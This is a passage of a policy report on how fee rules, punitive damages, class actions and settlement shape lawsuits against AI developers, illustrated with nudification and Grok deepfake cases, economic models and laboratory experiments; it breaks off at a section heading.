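# Private lawsuits as a check on AI developers: how fee rules, punitive damages and class actions change their effect

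## How a lawsuit is paid for, and how it could make an AI developer more careful

A private lawsuit is a claim that one person or company brings in court against another, usually for money. Such suits matter to AI policy because they can compensate people whom an AI system has harmed, and because the prospect of paying can push the company that developed the system to take more care. Lawyers and economists call this second effect deterrence. Its strength depends a good deal on rules that look merely procedural, especially those about who pays the lawyers.

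Around 2024, Molly Kelley, a Minnesota law student with two children and a full-time job, found out that a close family friend had used a "nudification" site, which uses AI to turn pictures of clothed people into realistic nudes, on photographs of her. He had done the same to about 80 women, according to The 19th's *Minnesota passes the nation's first ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), using ordinary photographs from private Facebook pages. One of the women told state lawmakers that she had been afraid to leave her house for weeks, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*. Kelley searched pornography sites for the images and found none. She could find no law that let her sue anyone. Laws against spreading intimate images did not apply because the man had kept the images on his own computer. The state's revenge-porn law did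 not fit either, and possessing the pictures was not a crime because all the women were adults.

### Whom a victim could sue

If the law had been more favorable to Kelley, her obvious target would have been the user, the man who uploaded the photographs. She might also have sued the company behind the app. A New Jersey teenager, for instance, is suing the company that operates the ClothOff app, and her lawyers include a Yale law professor and several students, as Fox News reported. Another possible defendant is the developer of the underlying image model, which is often a different company. The San Francisco City Attorney (2024) described in a complaint how nudification sites exploit open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. If the picture spreads, the platform that carries it is also a possible defendant. Plaintiffs can sue several of these parties at once, as three women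 did in Arizona in January 2026 when they sued both men and companies, according to Axios' *Women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026).

A judgment against the user stops one man, and a judgment against the app stops one site, which another can replace the next week using the same free model. A platform can act only after someone posts the image, which never happened in Kelley's case. The developer, however, decides what pictures the model learns from and which requests it refuses before anyone uploads a victim's photograph. Women suing over xAI's chatbot Grok allege that Google and OpenAI filter sexual and abusive material out of their training data, that xAI does not, and that a filtered Grok could not have made the images (summarised in Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). xAI blames users and has sued one of them (Moon,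 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

The argument for suing developers is weaker for open-source models. Once outsiders have a copy, the developer cannot add safeguards to it, so a lawsuit can influence only the next release.

### From harm to changed conduct

For a lawsuit to make a developer more careful, a whole series of things has to go right.

1. The victim learns who did it. Kelley knew the man, but an anonymous account can hide a user, and a finished image rarely shows which model produced it.
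2. She finds a lawyer. The Chandra Law Firm, an Ohio practice that handles intimate-image cases, tells prospective clients that it is likelier to work for a share of the winnings if the defendant can pay.
3. She files, which requires a law that gives her a claim.
4. The suit survives early dismissal. At this stage the company argues that even if every alleged fact is true, the law offers no remedy, and the judge can end the case before anyone produces evidence.
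5. She settles or wins.
6. She collects the money. Some defendants are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay what a court might award, and so the threat of an award hardly moves them.
7. The company concludes that safeguards cost less than the next suit.

If any step fails, the effect is lost, or nearly all of it, since even a company that wins at step four has had to pay lawyers. Some victims also drop out at each step, and these losses add up. Suppose a missing filter does $50,000 of harm to each of 200 people, $10 million in all, and installing it would have cost $2 million. A company that expected to pay for all the harm would install the filter. If only one victim in ten ever collects, the company expects to pay $1 million, so the filter would cost more than it saved. This is why so much research concerns the claim rate, the share of harmed people who bring a claim.

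Kelley's own case failed at step three, and she spent two years helping to fix that step. The resulting Minnesota statute, which took effect on 1 August 2026, allows a person depicted in a nudified image to sue whoever owns or controls the tool, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. xAI challenged the statute as a breach of free speech. A district judge refused to suspend it, but on 2 October a federal appeals court put it on hold while the challenge continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026), so step three fails again for now.

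### Who pays the lawyers

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. In a 2015 Supreme Court opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas called this a "bedrock principle" but noted that a statute or contract can override it (discussed in Mann, *Divided Court rules that "American Rule" bars fees for litigation*). Under the English rule, or loser pays, the loser pays its own costs and all or part of the winner's. One-way fee shifting favours plaintiffs because a winning plaintiff recovers her legal fees from the defendant, but a losing plaintiff does not pay the defendant's. Under a contingency fee agreement, the client's lawyer takes a share of the recovery and gets nothing if the case fails.

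One invented case shows how far these arrangements differ. A victim stands to win $60,000, and each side spends $30,000 on lawyers.

| Arrangement | If she wins | If she loses |
|---|---|---|
| American rule, lawyer paid by the hour | She keeps $30,000 | She pays $30,000 |
| American rule, one-third contingency fee | She keeps $40,000 | She pays nothing |
| One-way fee shifting, lawyer paid by the hour | She keeps $60,000 | She pays $30,000 |
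| English rule, lawyer paid by the hour | She keeps $60,000 | She pays $60,000 |

In practice, winners recover less than the table shows. Katz (1998) points out in *Indemnity of Legal Fees*, a survey of the economic literature, that courts under the English rule allow only the fees they consider reasonable. These are often less than lawyers charge, and winners pay the difference. Katz treats the pure American and English rules as two ends of a spectrum, with real legal systems falling along it.

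The outcome in the bottom right-hand cell frightens people. Vargo's *The American Rule on Attorney Fee Allocation* describes the case of Pauline Hughes, a London widow who won $396,000 from the doctors who had treated her husband before his death. The doctors won on appeal, so Hughes lost the award and owed $144,000 for their lawyers and $146,000 for her own. After a public outcry, the lawyers cut the total from $290,000 to $216,000. A contingency fee would have spared her the bill for her own lawyers, but she would still have owed the doctors' legal fees.

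England has since changed the rule for cases like hers. The loser still generally pays, but under the rules published by the Ministry of Justice, a defendant in a death or personal injury claim can ordinarily enforce a costs order only up to the amount the claimant has won. A claimant who wins nothing therefore usually owes nothing toward the defendant's costs, unless the court strikes the claim out or finds it fundamentally dishonest. Someone who sues over a fake image for misuse of private information, without claiming an injury, does not get this protection.

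In the United States, one-way fee shifting is common in civil rights, consumer and antitrust law, and Congress extended it to the disclosure of intimate images in 2022. The U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* lets a victim recover reasonable attorney's fees from a person who disclosed the picture without her consent. This would not have helped Kelley, because her friend disclosed nothing. Contracts can shift fees too, and Katz cites evidence that such terms tend to favour whoever drafted them, as when a lease makes the tenant pay the landlord's lawyers but not the reverse. Unlike Kelley, who never agreed to any terms, a person harmed by a chatbot has usually accepted the company's terms.

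Offer-of-judgment rules can penalize a plaintiff for refusing a settlement. If the company in the invented case offers $70,000, and the victim refuses and then wins only $60,000, she must pay some of the costs the company ran up after its offer. The rule in American federal courts, Rule 68, normally doesn't count lawyers' fees as costs, so the penalty is often small.

None of this helps much when the claim is tiny. Katz gives the example of a consumer with a defective ballpoint pen. The seller knows that any court proceeding would cost more than the pen, so the threat to sue is empty. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of many with similar claims, so a million buyers of a $2 pen have a $2 million case. Europe's nearest equivalent is the representative action, which an approved organisation brings on the victims' behalf.

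### What a court can award

Compensatory damages compensate for harm that the plaintiff proves, such as therapy bills, lost wages or distress. Harm from a fake image can be real but hard to put a figure on, so some laws offer statutory damages, a fixed sum that a plaintiff can claim without proving the size of her loss. The federal intimate-images law sets this sum at $150,000 and calls it liquidated damages. In *Aaron v. Ferrell*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, a woman whose romantic rival had shared her private video on Facebook disclaimed any actual damages and asked for the fixed sum. The magistrate judge found in her favour in July 2025, but the defendant was a private individual who may not have been able to pay it.

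Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish and deter serious misconduct. If a company knew its filter was off and left it off to attract users, a jury might award a victim $50,000 for her harm and another $500,000 as punishment. The Minnesota statute allows compensation of up to three times the actual harm, and punitive damages as well. In theory, extra damages of either kind can make up for the victims who never sue. In the earlier example, where one victim in ten collects, the company would bear the full cost of the harm only if it paid each victim who collects ten times her loss.

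### What the victim has to prove

Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, for example by releasing an image tool without testing what it would do with photographs of real people. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm however careful it was. Product cases often turn on a design defect, which is a flaw in the product's design rather than an error in making one unit. Complaints about AI systems tend to take this form because a missing filter affects every user of a model. The law professor Ryan Calo, in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, expects American courts to refuse strict liability if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while the standards of reasonable practice are still forming. Anat Lior, another law professor whom Axios interviewed, is less worried about proof. She argues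 that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. A fake nude is arguably a similar case, though the company can answer that a user worked hard to get round its safeguards, a defence the car's maker does not have. Lawyers avoid relying on one theory. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the first Grok class action listed eleven claims, including negligence and product liability.

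### What a suit can produce

A lawsuit can produce information as well as compensation. In discovery, the stage of an American case when each side must hand over documents that the other requests, a plaintiff might obtain messages in which engineers discussed a safeguard and managers rejected it. Regulators, journalists and other victims can use such documents if they become public. An early dismissal or a quick confidential settlement usually cuts off this information. Discovery also puts pressure on the other side because, as Katz notes, a party can cheaply draw up a long list of requests that its opponent must spend heavily to answer.

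Deterrence is the third thing a lawsuit can produce, and it does not follow automatically from the other two. A company can pay a settlement as a cost of business and change nothing. It can also win a suit and still change its product, because the publicity hurt or because the next plaintiff may do better. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost as "private attorneys general". That is true only if their suits deter companies, and a large settlement is not enough to prove that they do.

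Public bodies and courts have other ways to press a developer. Regulators can fine it, as they can under the EU's AI Act when a company fails to label certain AI-generated content. State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf, as those of Virginia and Oregon did over Grok in November 2026 under consumer protection statutes (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. The British MP Jess Asato wants the High Court in London to order permanent technical measures that keep Grok from generating images of her (Tech Times UK, *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images*, 2026).

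### What kinds of evidence bear on deterrence

Nobody can count the harms that a company prevented, so researchers study deterrence indirectly. Economic models predict what a company and a victim would do under each fee rule if both weighed costs and benefits. They can show the direction in which a rule should change behavior, and under what assumptions, but not whether real companies respond that way. In laboratory experiments, researchers can change only the fee rule and measure how much care people take, but the participants are volunteers playing for modest sums.

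Changes in fee law and comparisons between countries are good evidence on whether people sue, because they involve real claimants and real money. They are weaker evidence on how carefully potential defendants behave, because court records list claims but not precautions. Data on damages and settlements show who gets paid and how much, but the cases that reach trial are not a random sample, since parties tend to settle when both can foresee the outcome. The history of product liability, from cars to medicines, offers long records of injuries and product changes, but regulators and public opinion were often pushing manufacturers in the same direction at the same time.

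The AI cases of 2024 to 2026 involve the companies this report is about, but they make it even harder to separate the effect of a lawsuit from that of other pressures. In Hendrix's account of Grok in January 2026, a class action, a letter from 35 state attorneys general and a formal EU investigation arrived within weeks of one another. Each could have contributed to any safeguard that xAI added afterwards.

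## What economic models predict about fee rules and care

Economists usually model a lawsuit as an investment, which the victim makes if she expects to recover more than she spends. The developer estimates roughly how many victims will sue and what each suit will cost, then decides how much to spend on safeguards. The models share these two calculations but differ in many other ways.

### When suing pays

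The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (1981), in *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial*, worked through the victim's calculation under several fee rules. Let p be the probability that she wins, J the award, Cp her own legal costs and Cd the defendant's. If she cares only about the average result, the value of suing is:

- American rule: pJ − Cp
- English rule: pJ − (1 − p)(Cp + Cd)
- One-way fee shifting: pJ − (1 − p)Cp

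Here 1 − p is her chance of losing, the only outcome that leaves her with legal costs under the last two rules.

Since pJ appears in every line, only the costs matter when comparing the rules. The English rule is better for her than the American rule when (1 − p)(Cp + Cd) is less than Cp, which rearranges to p > Cd/(Cp + Cd). If both sides spend the same amount, she needs a better than even chance of winning. If the developer spends three times as much, she needs a better than 75% chance. The developer can raise the threshold by hiring more lawyers, at least up to any limit the court sets on recoverable fees.

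Suppose the victim of a sexual deepfake sues a developer for $60,000. Both sides need expert witnesses on how the model works, so she spends $100,000 and the company spends $300,000. The table shows the value of suing. Its last row uses $150,000, the liquidated damages set by the federal intimate-images law, instead of $60,000.

| Award and chance of winning | American rule | English rule | One-way fee shifting |
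|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000, 60% | −$64,000 | −$124,000 | −$4,000 |
| $60,000, 90% | −$46,000 | +$14,000 | +$44,000 |
| $150,000, 60% | −$10,000 | −$70,000 | +$50,000 |

Under the American rule, the $60,000 claim would lose money even if she were certain to win, because her costs exceed the award. It is worth bringing under the English rule only if her chance of winning is above 87%, and under one-way shifting only if it is above 62.5%. At a 60% chance, neither the larger fixed sum nor one-way shifting alone makes the suit worth bringing, but together they give it an expected value of $50,000. The federal law combines the two, but only against people who disclose an image.

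Katz concludes from this algebra that the English rule generally favours small claims that are likely to win, while the American rule favours large claims that are less likely to. The English rule is therefore a problem for anyone bringing a new kind of case. The first suits over a new technology are usually unlikely to win because no court has ruled on the question, but Katz notes that a suit that clarifies the law can be worth having even when it will probably fail.

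The English rule's effect on AI cases also depends on what plaintiffs must prove. Shavell expected it to reduce suits over car accidents, where the victim must show fault and often can't, and to increase suits over "ultrahazardous" activities, where strict liability makes winning likely. If American courts require proof of negligence for AI, as Ryan Calo expects, AI cases would probably be more like car accident cases.

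### Risk, contingency fees and pooled costs

The formulas treat a certain $10,000 and a one-in-ten chance of $100,000 as equally good, but most people don't. Shavell describes a plaintiff who has $5,000 and faces legal costs of $1,000 for a possible award of $10,000. If she were indifferent to risk, she would sue whenever her chance of winning exceeded 10%. With an ordinary dislike of risk, she would need a chance of about 13.5%.

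The effect grows with the gap between winning and losing, which is J under the American rule, J + Cp under one-way shifting and J + Cp + Cd under the English rule. In the deepfake claim, these gaps are $60,000, $160,000 and $460,000. The English rule makes the claim worthwhile in only one case in the table, the +$14,000, and that case carries a one-in-ten chance of owing $400,000. Few people would take that risk, though someone with no savings might, since nobody can collect $400,000 from her.

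A contingency fee moves the risk to the lawyer, who can spread it over many cases, but it does not reduce the cost of suing. Under the American rule, the victim and her lawyer together still expect to lose $64,000 on the $60,000 claim. With a one-third fee, the lawyer expects to receive $12,000 for $100,000 of work, and with a 60% chance of winning would need an award of $500,000 to break even.

A class action changes the calculation because many victims share one set of costs. Suppose it costs the plaintiffs' side $2 million however many people join, and each person still has a 60% chance of winning $60,000. Their expected winnings exceed the cost once 56 people join. The 80 or so women whose photographs Molly Kelley's friend used would have been enough, if there had been a company they could sue and a court had let them sue together.

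Cheaper legal work would help too, and AI may provide it. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2024), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, imagine a traveller whom an airline owes $50. He would never pay a lawyer $500 to recover it, but he might pay $10 for an AI adviser. If such tools cut the deepfake victim's costs from $100,000 to $20,000, her 60% claim for $60,000 would be worth $16,000 under the American rule, but still −$92,000 under the English rule, where most of what she risks paying is the company's legal bill. Amir and colleagues also warn that courts have penalised people who filed AI-written arguments containing errors.

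The formulas also treat the plaintiff as committing to the whole cost at the start, which makes suing look worse than it is, because she can quit partway. Katz compares a lawsuit to a financial option, in which the plaintiff pays at each stage for the right to continue. Take the $150,000 claim under the American rule, worth −$10,000 in the table, and suppose that the first $20,000 of her costs gets her through discovery. There is a 40% chance that the company's documents are damning, which would raise her chance of winning to 95%. Otherwise it falls to about 37%, and she drops the case instead of spending the remaining $80,000. Because she can quit, the suit is worth +$5,000. This is one reason that companies fight so hard for early dismissal.

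### Why the sides settle, and how much they spend

According to Shavell (2026), *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, more than 99% of cases in American federal courts end without a trial. Many of them end because a judge dismisses them or the plaintiff gives up.

In the simplest model of settlement, the two sides may disagree about the plaintiff's chance of winning. Let Pp be her estimate and Pd the defendant's, J the judgment if she wins, and Cp and Cd the two sides' legal costs. Under the American rule, she will accept anything above PpJ − Cp, and the company will pay up to PdJ + Cd. They can therefore settle if (Pp − Pd)J is no more than Cp + Cd, the legal costs they would save. Under the English rule, they can settle if (Pp − Pd)(J + Cp + Cd) is no more than Cp + Cd. The loser now pays both sides' costs, so the same disagreement involves more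 money and a settlement is harder to reach.

In Shavell's 1981 example, $10,000 is at stake, and a trial would cost the plaintiff $1,000 and the defendant $1,500. The plaintiff thinks they have a 72% chance of winning, while the defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is 50%. Under the American rule, each side pays its own costs, so the plaintiff expects to be awarded $2,200 more than the defendant expects to have to pay. That gap is less than the $2,500 a trial would cost them in total, so they settle. Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs, which raises the amount at stake to $12,500 and the gap to $2,750, so they go to trial.

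*Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (Helland and Yoon, 2014) summarises the main disagreements among economists about whether the English rule leads to more trials. In a 1984 model by Lucian Bebchuk, trials happen because the defendant privately knows how likely it is to lose, and the English rule again makes them more common. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde showed in 1986 that this effect vanishes if the private information concerns only the size of the harm. John Donohue argued in 1991 that the fee rule should not change the settlement rate, because the parties can bargain over legal costs like anything else, so any difference must come from obstacles to bargaining. Katz reports that Mitchell Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld concluded in 1998 that the extra cases the English rule sends to trial are weaker than those that would have been tried anyway, so the average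 quality of tried cases falls. *Optimal Fee-Shifting Rules* (Dari-Mattiacci and Saraceno, 2016) models a dispute in which both sides hold private evidence and both make offers. In this model, a well-designed rule for shifting court fees leaves the settlement rate unchanged, because each side adjusts its offer to allow for what the other may know.

Bebchuk's assumption seems closest to the AI cases. The developer knows what its tests showed and which safeguards its managers rejected, and the plaintiff doesn't. When a statute fixes the award, neither side has much private information about its size, so the dispute is mainly about liability. But an individual frightened of having to pay a company's legal bill may well settle for very little, which would make a trial less likely.

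Economists agree more about how fee rules affect legal spending. Under the American rule, a plaintiff keeps spending on lawyers as long as each extra dollar adds more than a dollar to her expected award. The English rule gives her two reasons to spend more. Winning is worth more because she also avoids the legal bills, and each extra dollar costs her less because the defendant may have to repay it. Katz, who explained this mechanism in a 1987 paper, gives the example of a plaintiff whom both sides think 90% likely to win. Another dollar of legal work costs her 10 cents on average, but it costs the defendant 90 cents, so the rule most helps the side more likely to win.

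Braeutigam, Owen and Panzar (1984), in *An Economic Analysis of Alternative Fee Shifting Systems*, proved that combined spending on a given case is higher under the English rule than under the American rule. It is also higher under one-way shifting, whether only a losing defendant or only a losing plaintiff pays the other side's lawyers. One side may spend less, but the other side's increase more than offsets the reduction. Their model leaves out settlement and contingency fees. It also casts doubt on the threshold in the earlier algebra, because once the parties choose how much to spend, the model doesn't establish whether the English rule screens out weak cases or lets more of them in.

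Limits on recoverable fees weaken the effect. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim find in *Rent-Seeking and Litigation* (2015) that an English rule with a cap on the fees the loser repays can reduce the number of suits and possibly total spending. Because courts cap these fees, this result may matter more in practice than results for the uncapped rule.

### How careful the developer chooses to be

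The developer chooses how much to spend on care, x, to minimise its total expected cost, x + a(x)z, where a(x) is the probability of harm at that level of care and z is the amount it expects to pay if harm occurs. It therefore spends on care until another dollar would save only a dollar of expected payments. The courts affect this choice only through z.

In a numerical example in Shavell's 2026 paper, the chance of an accident is 50% if the company takes no care, and it falls as the company spends more, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the company expects to pay $90,000 per accident, it spends $2,021 on care and the chance drops to 2.4%. If only one victim in a hundred claims, the expected payment falls to $900, and Shavell's formula gives $112 of care and a 24% chance of an accident. If the expected payment is below $200, the company spends nothing on care.

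That paper is mainly about settlement, which affects z in two opposite ways. In Shavell's opening example, a victim with $100,000 of harm must spend $45,000 on preparation before she can bargain or go to trial. A trial would then cost her $60,000 and the defendant $65,000. If the law banned settlement, she would gain $40,000 from the trial, less than the preparation cost, so she would not sue and the defendant would have no reason to be careful. With settlement she can expect perhaps $90,000, so she sues. But if she would have sued anyway, settlement weakens deterrence, because the defendant pays $90,000 rather than the $165,000 a trial would have cost.

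Fee rules change how much a developer saves by being careful if it is sued. Suppose that courts never make mistakes and that the standard is negligence, so a careful developer always wins and a careless one always loses. In the $60,000 deepfake case under the American rule, the careful company pays $300,000 for its defence and the careless one pays $360,000, a difference of $60,000. The difference is $160,000 under one-way shifting and $460,000 under the English rule. These are the same three figures that measured the victim's risk. The English rule therefore rewards care most in each suit, but it is also the rule most likely to deter victims from suing.

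Katz reports that if courts made no errors, the English rule could produce full compliance and no lawsuits, because every victim of a careless company would have a credible threat to sue. Once a model allows for court errors, neither the English nor the American rule gives ideal incentives. In a 1993 *Vanderbilt Law Review* article, Hylton complained that empirical researchers had concentrated on filing and settlement and neglected compliance with the law. Hylton's own model, as Katz summarises it, favours one-way fee shifting for plaintiffs, but it assumes that nothing the victim does affects the expected harm. That assumption nearly holds for Kelley, whose only contribution was to have photographs on Facebook, but it fits less well for a person who spends months talking to a chatbot.

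Even a rule that gets developers to take more care may not produce the right number of lawsuits. Shavell argued in 1981 that a victim deciding whether to sue counts only her own gains and costs. She ignores what her suit costs the company and the courts, which can lead to too many suits, and how it might make other people safer, which can lead to too few. For example, a suit that would leave the plaintiff $10,000 worse off might push a company to install a filter that protects hundreds of people. She has no financial reason to bring it, though she might sue out of anger or principle, which these models leave out.

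### How large damages would have to be

*Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) argues that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Total damages should then equal the harm divided by the probability of being held liable, so that the extra damages make up for victims who never collect.

Suppose a developer's AI image tool produces sexual deepfakes of 10,000 people and does $60,000 of harm to each, or $600 million in all. If 1% of the victims sue and 60% of those win, 60 people collect a total of $3.6 million. Because only 0.6% of victims collect, damages would have to be about 167 times compensation, or $10 million per winner, for the developer to pay for all the harm. That is far above the single-digit ratios of punitive to compensatory damages that the US Supreme Court generally tolerates.

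Defence costs add to the pressure on the company. At $300,000 each, the 100 suits cost $30 million to defend, more than eight times what the company pays in damages. Counting these costs lowers the necessary multiple only to about 158. The company also pays them whether or not it was careful. Katz notes that they can lead companies to take too much care or to give up a useful activity.

A developer would still install a cheap safeguard even if it faced much less than the full $600 million. Its total bill in this example is $33.6 million. If a filter cost $2 million and prevented the harm, the company would install it just to avoid the legal fees. Weak deterrence matters most for expensive precautions, such as discarding a large part of the training data or delaying a release by six months.

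The claim rate affects the company's bill far more than the division of fees does. With the same 100 suits, one-way fee shifting would raise the bill from $33.6 million to $39.6 million. If it also persuaded 5% of victims to sue instead of 1%, the bill would be $198 million. Fee rules cannot increase claims from victims who never find out what happened to them.

A high multiple also raises the claim rate. Ten million dollars per winner would attract far more than 1% of victims. If 20% sued and the courts kept the multiple at 167, the company would pay $12 billion, twenty times the harm. Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che propose letting the state keep part of the award, so that the plaintiff receives less than the defendant pays. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) proposes using a tax alongside liability to make up for the injurers who escape suit. Katz cites a 1993 result by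 Louis Kaplow that multiplied damages achieve the same deterrence as fee shifting at lower cost, because they draw in the plaintiffs who can litigate most cheaply.

The economists' rule also conflicts with how courts think about punishment. Calandrillo, in the *George Washington Law Review*, argues that courts should not require intentional or morally reprehensible conduct, because deterrence calls for punitive damages whenever a defendant has previously escaped liability, even by luck. On that view, a developer that meant no harm should still pay multiplied damages if its victims are hard to trace. Most jurors would probably find that odd, which is one reason to doubt that awards will ever follow the formula.

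### Developers that cannot pay

Larger awards have no effect on a company that already can't pay smaller ones. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that an injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Such a company may take too little care, and it may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage.

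The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $600 million harm from 10% to 2%, preventing $48 million of harm on average. A start-up with $120 million can't lose more than that. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the start-up 8% of $120 million, or $9.6 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the start-up wouldn't install it. Under negligence, installing the safeguard would free the start-up from liability completely, saving it 10% of $120 million, or $12 million, so it would install the safeguard. With $90 million, it wouldn't do so under either rule. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* disputes the general claim, finding that negligence can do better or worse than strict liability depending on the kind of precaution.

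Insurance may not solve this, because Shavell found that companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would not otherwise have had to pay. When companies do buy cover, the effect on care depends on whether the insurer can see what they are doing. An insurer can probably check that an image filter is running, but it would have more trouble judging whether managers take their safety staff's warnings seriously.

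Lawmakers can require companies to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance. Shavell analysed both remedies in a later paper. Amir and colleagues want insurance for AI legal advisers, with premiums that depend on the system's measured performance. They point out that a small company can deploy such a service to thousands of users at little cost, and that one systematic error could then cause more damage than the company is worth. The largest AI developers could pay the $600 million in the deepfake example without going bankrupt, though it would hurt them.

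### Where the models fit AI badly

Most of these models assume one injurer, one victim and a harm of known monetary value. Shavell's 2026 model also assumes that a victim who goes to trial always wins. AI cases can involve several injurers and many victims, the harm can be hard to value, and a victim who goes to trial can lose.

Causation is often uncertain. Deepfakes are hard to trace to a model, and when someone who confided in a chatbot comes to harm, the company can point to other possible causes in that person's life. Amir and colleagues argue that the opacity of AI systems makes fault and causation so expensive to prove that many claims are not worth bringing. In the formulas, this lowers p and raises Cp. Even if the deepfake victim's costs stayed the same, halving her chance of winning to 30% would turn the best result in the table, the +$50,000 from one-way shifting and statutory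 damages, into −$25,000. Users may also have signed away claims by accepting a service's terms. Amir and colleagues say many AI legal services ask users to do this.

Several parties usually contribute to the harm. If a court assigned a quarter of the responsibility for a deepfake to the model's developer and the rest to the user and the app, the developer's expected damages in the earlier example would fall from $3.6 million to $900,000, even though its filter might have prevented the whole harm. Some legal systems let a victim collect the full amount from any one responsible party. She will then sue the richest one, which ends up paying for the misconduct of people it could not fully control. If that is the developer, it has a stronger incentive to take care, perhaps too strong if users and apps expect someone else to pay.

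Finally, the damages rule needs a dollar figure for the harm, and sexual humiliation has no market price. If a jury awards $20,000 for something the victim would have paid $200,000 to avoid, the developer will take care as if the harm were a tenth of its true size. Statutory damages don't solve this, because a flat $150,000 is too much for some pictures and too little for others. Some of the harm also falls on people who could never sue. If a woman takes down her photographs because of what happened to a colleague, no court will add her loss to the colleague's award.

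## Laboratory experiments on fee rules and precaution

Most laboratory tests of the economic models measure whether the two sides settle and how much they spend on lawyers. A group at the University of Lausanne also measured how much care potential defendants took, by letting them pay to make the harm less likely.

### A game about careless doctors

Massenot, Maraki and Thöni (2021), in *Litigation Spending and Care under the English and American Rules*, compared the two fee rules in a game for pairs of students. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022), in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*, reused part of the data and set out the game in detail. One student plays a doctor and the other a patient. A round goes as follows:

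1. The doctor learns what it would cost to be careful, which varies at random from 20 to 90 points, and decides whether to pay. A careful doctor has a 10% chance of making an error that costs the patient 100 points. A careless one has a 50% chance.
2. In some versions, the two can settle. The doctor names the most she would pay and the patient the least he would take, and if the figures overlap, she pays the midpoint.
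3. If they don't settle, both choose at the same moment how much to spend on their case. A computer plays the judge and rules for the higher spender, except that the side in the right gets a head start of 20 points. A careless doctor therefore has to outspend the patient by at least 20 to win.

In theory, an error under the American rule costs a careless doctor an average of 100 points in damages and legal spending, and a careful doctor 80. Given their error rates, a careless doctor loses an average of 50 points a round and a careful one loses 8 plus the price of care. A doctor interested only in money would therefore pay for care whenever it cost less than 42 points. Of that 42-point saving, 40 points come from making fewer errors and 2 from having a better position in court.

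Players took more care and spent more in court than predicted. Without settlement, doctors were predicted to choose care at three of the eight possible prices, or in 37.5% of rounds, but they chose it in 44.6%. Each side was predicted to spend 40 points in court but spent 53, so together they spent 106 points on a dispute over 100.

An error costs the doctor more under the English rule. Massenot and colleagues found, as the model predicted, that players spent more in court under that rule and that doctors took more care. *Legal compliance and litigation spending under the English and American rule* (Massenot, Maraki and Thoeni, 2016), an earlier version of the work, described the increase in spending as substantial and the increase in care as statistically significant.

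### What settlement changed

When the players could settle, the English rule raised spending in court even more, but it no longer affected care. It did not affect the settlement rate either. The 2016 version also reports that settlement rates were similar under the two rules for both strong and weak cases.

This result is the most important one for AI policy because few real cases reach trial. One possible explanation is that the English rule makes a trial riskier for both players. If the doctor is willing to pay more to avoid court and the patient is willing to accept less, the midpoint between those amounts may hardly move, so the doctor has no new reason to be careful.

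Under the American rule, settlement reduced the reward for care. Careful doctors who settled paid 58 points on average, although they had a slightly better than even chance of winning in court. Careless doctors paid about 80. The model therefore predicted that settlement would cut care to 12.5% of rounds. But doctors were careful in 50.2% of them, so something other than the expected payment was motivating them. Across all the versions that Guerra and colleagues analysed, 19% of doctors paid for care even when it cost 90 points. They suggest that these doctors disliked risk or losses, or misjudged probabilities. Some students may also not have wanted to hurt the patient.

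Players whose negotiations failed spent about 75 points each in court, compared with 53 when negotiation was not possible. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the failure may have angered them. The difference could also be a selection effect, since the toughest bargainers are the most likely to reach trial.

The bargaining in this game was crude, with each side making one offer before anyone had spent money on lawyers. Real parties bargain for months, often after discovery. The patient also knew whether the doctor had been careful, while a person suing an AI developer usually has to find that out.

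### When the judge does more of the work

Guerra and colleagues kept the American rule and varied the judge's role. In the party-led (adversarial) system of English-speaking countries, the two sides gather the evidence. In the judge-led (inquisitorial) system of continental Europe, the judge takes an active part, which should make the outcome depend more on the truth and less on legal spending. The experiment represented the judge-led system by raising the head start from 20 points to 70. The 234 participants, all students in Lausanne, played 40 rounds in about two hours and earned an average of 37 Swiss francs.

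| | Party-led | Judge-led |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per side, no settlement possible | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Spending per side after failed settlement | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Share of cases settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Doctors careful, no settlement possible | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Doctors careful, settlement possible | 50.2% | 56.8% |

The savings on lawyers are clear, but the gain in care is less certain. It is statistically significant only without settlement, and it loses significance once the analysis accounts for the prices of care that doctors drew. The pattern across the two settlement conditions is also roughly the reverse of what the model predicted. Because prices came in steps of ten, the model predicted no difference in care without settlement and a large one with it (12.5% against 37.5%).

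### Contingency fees and weak claims

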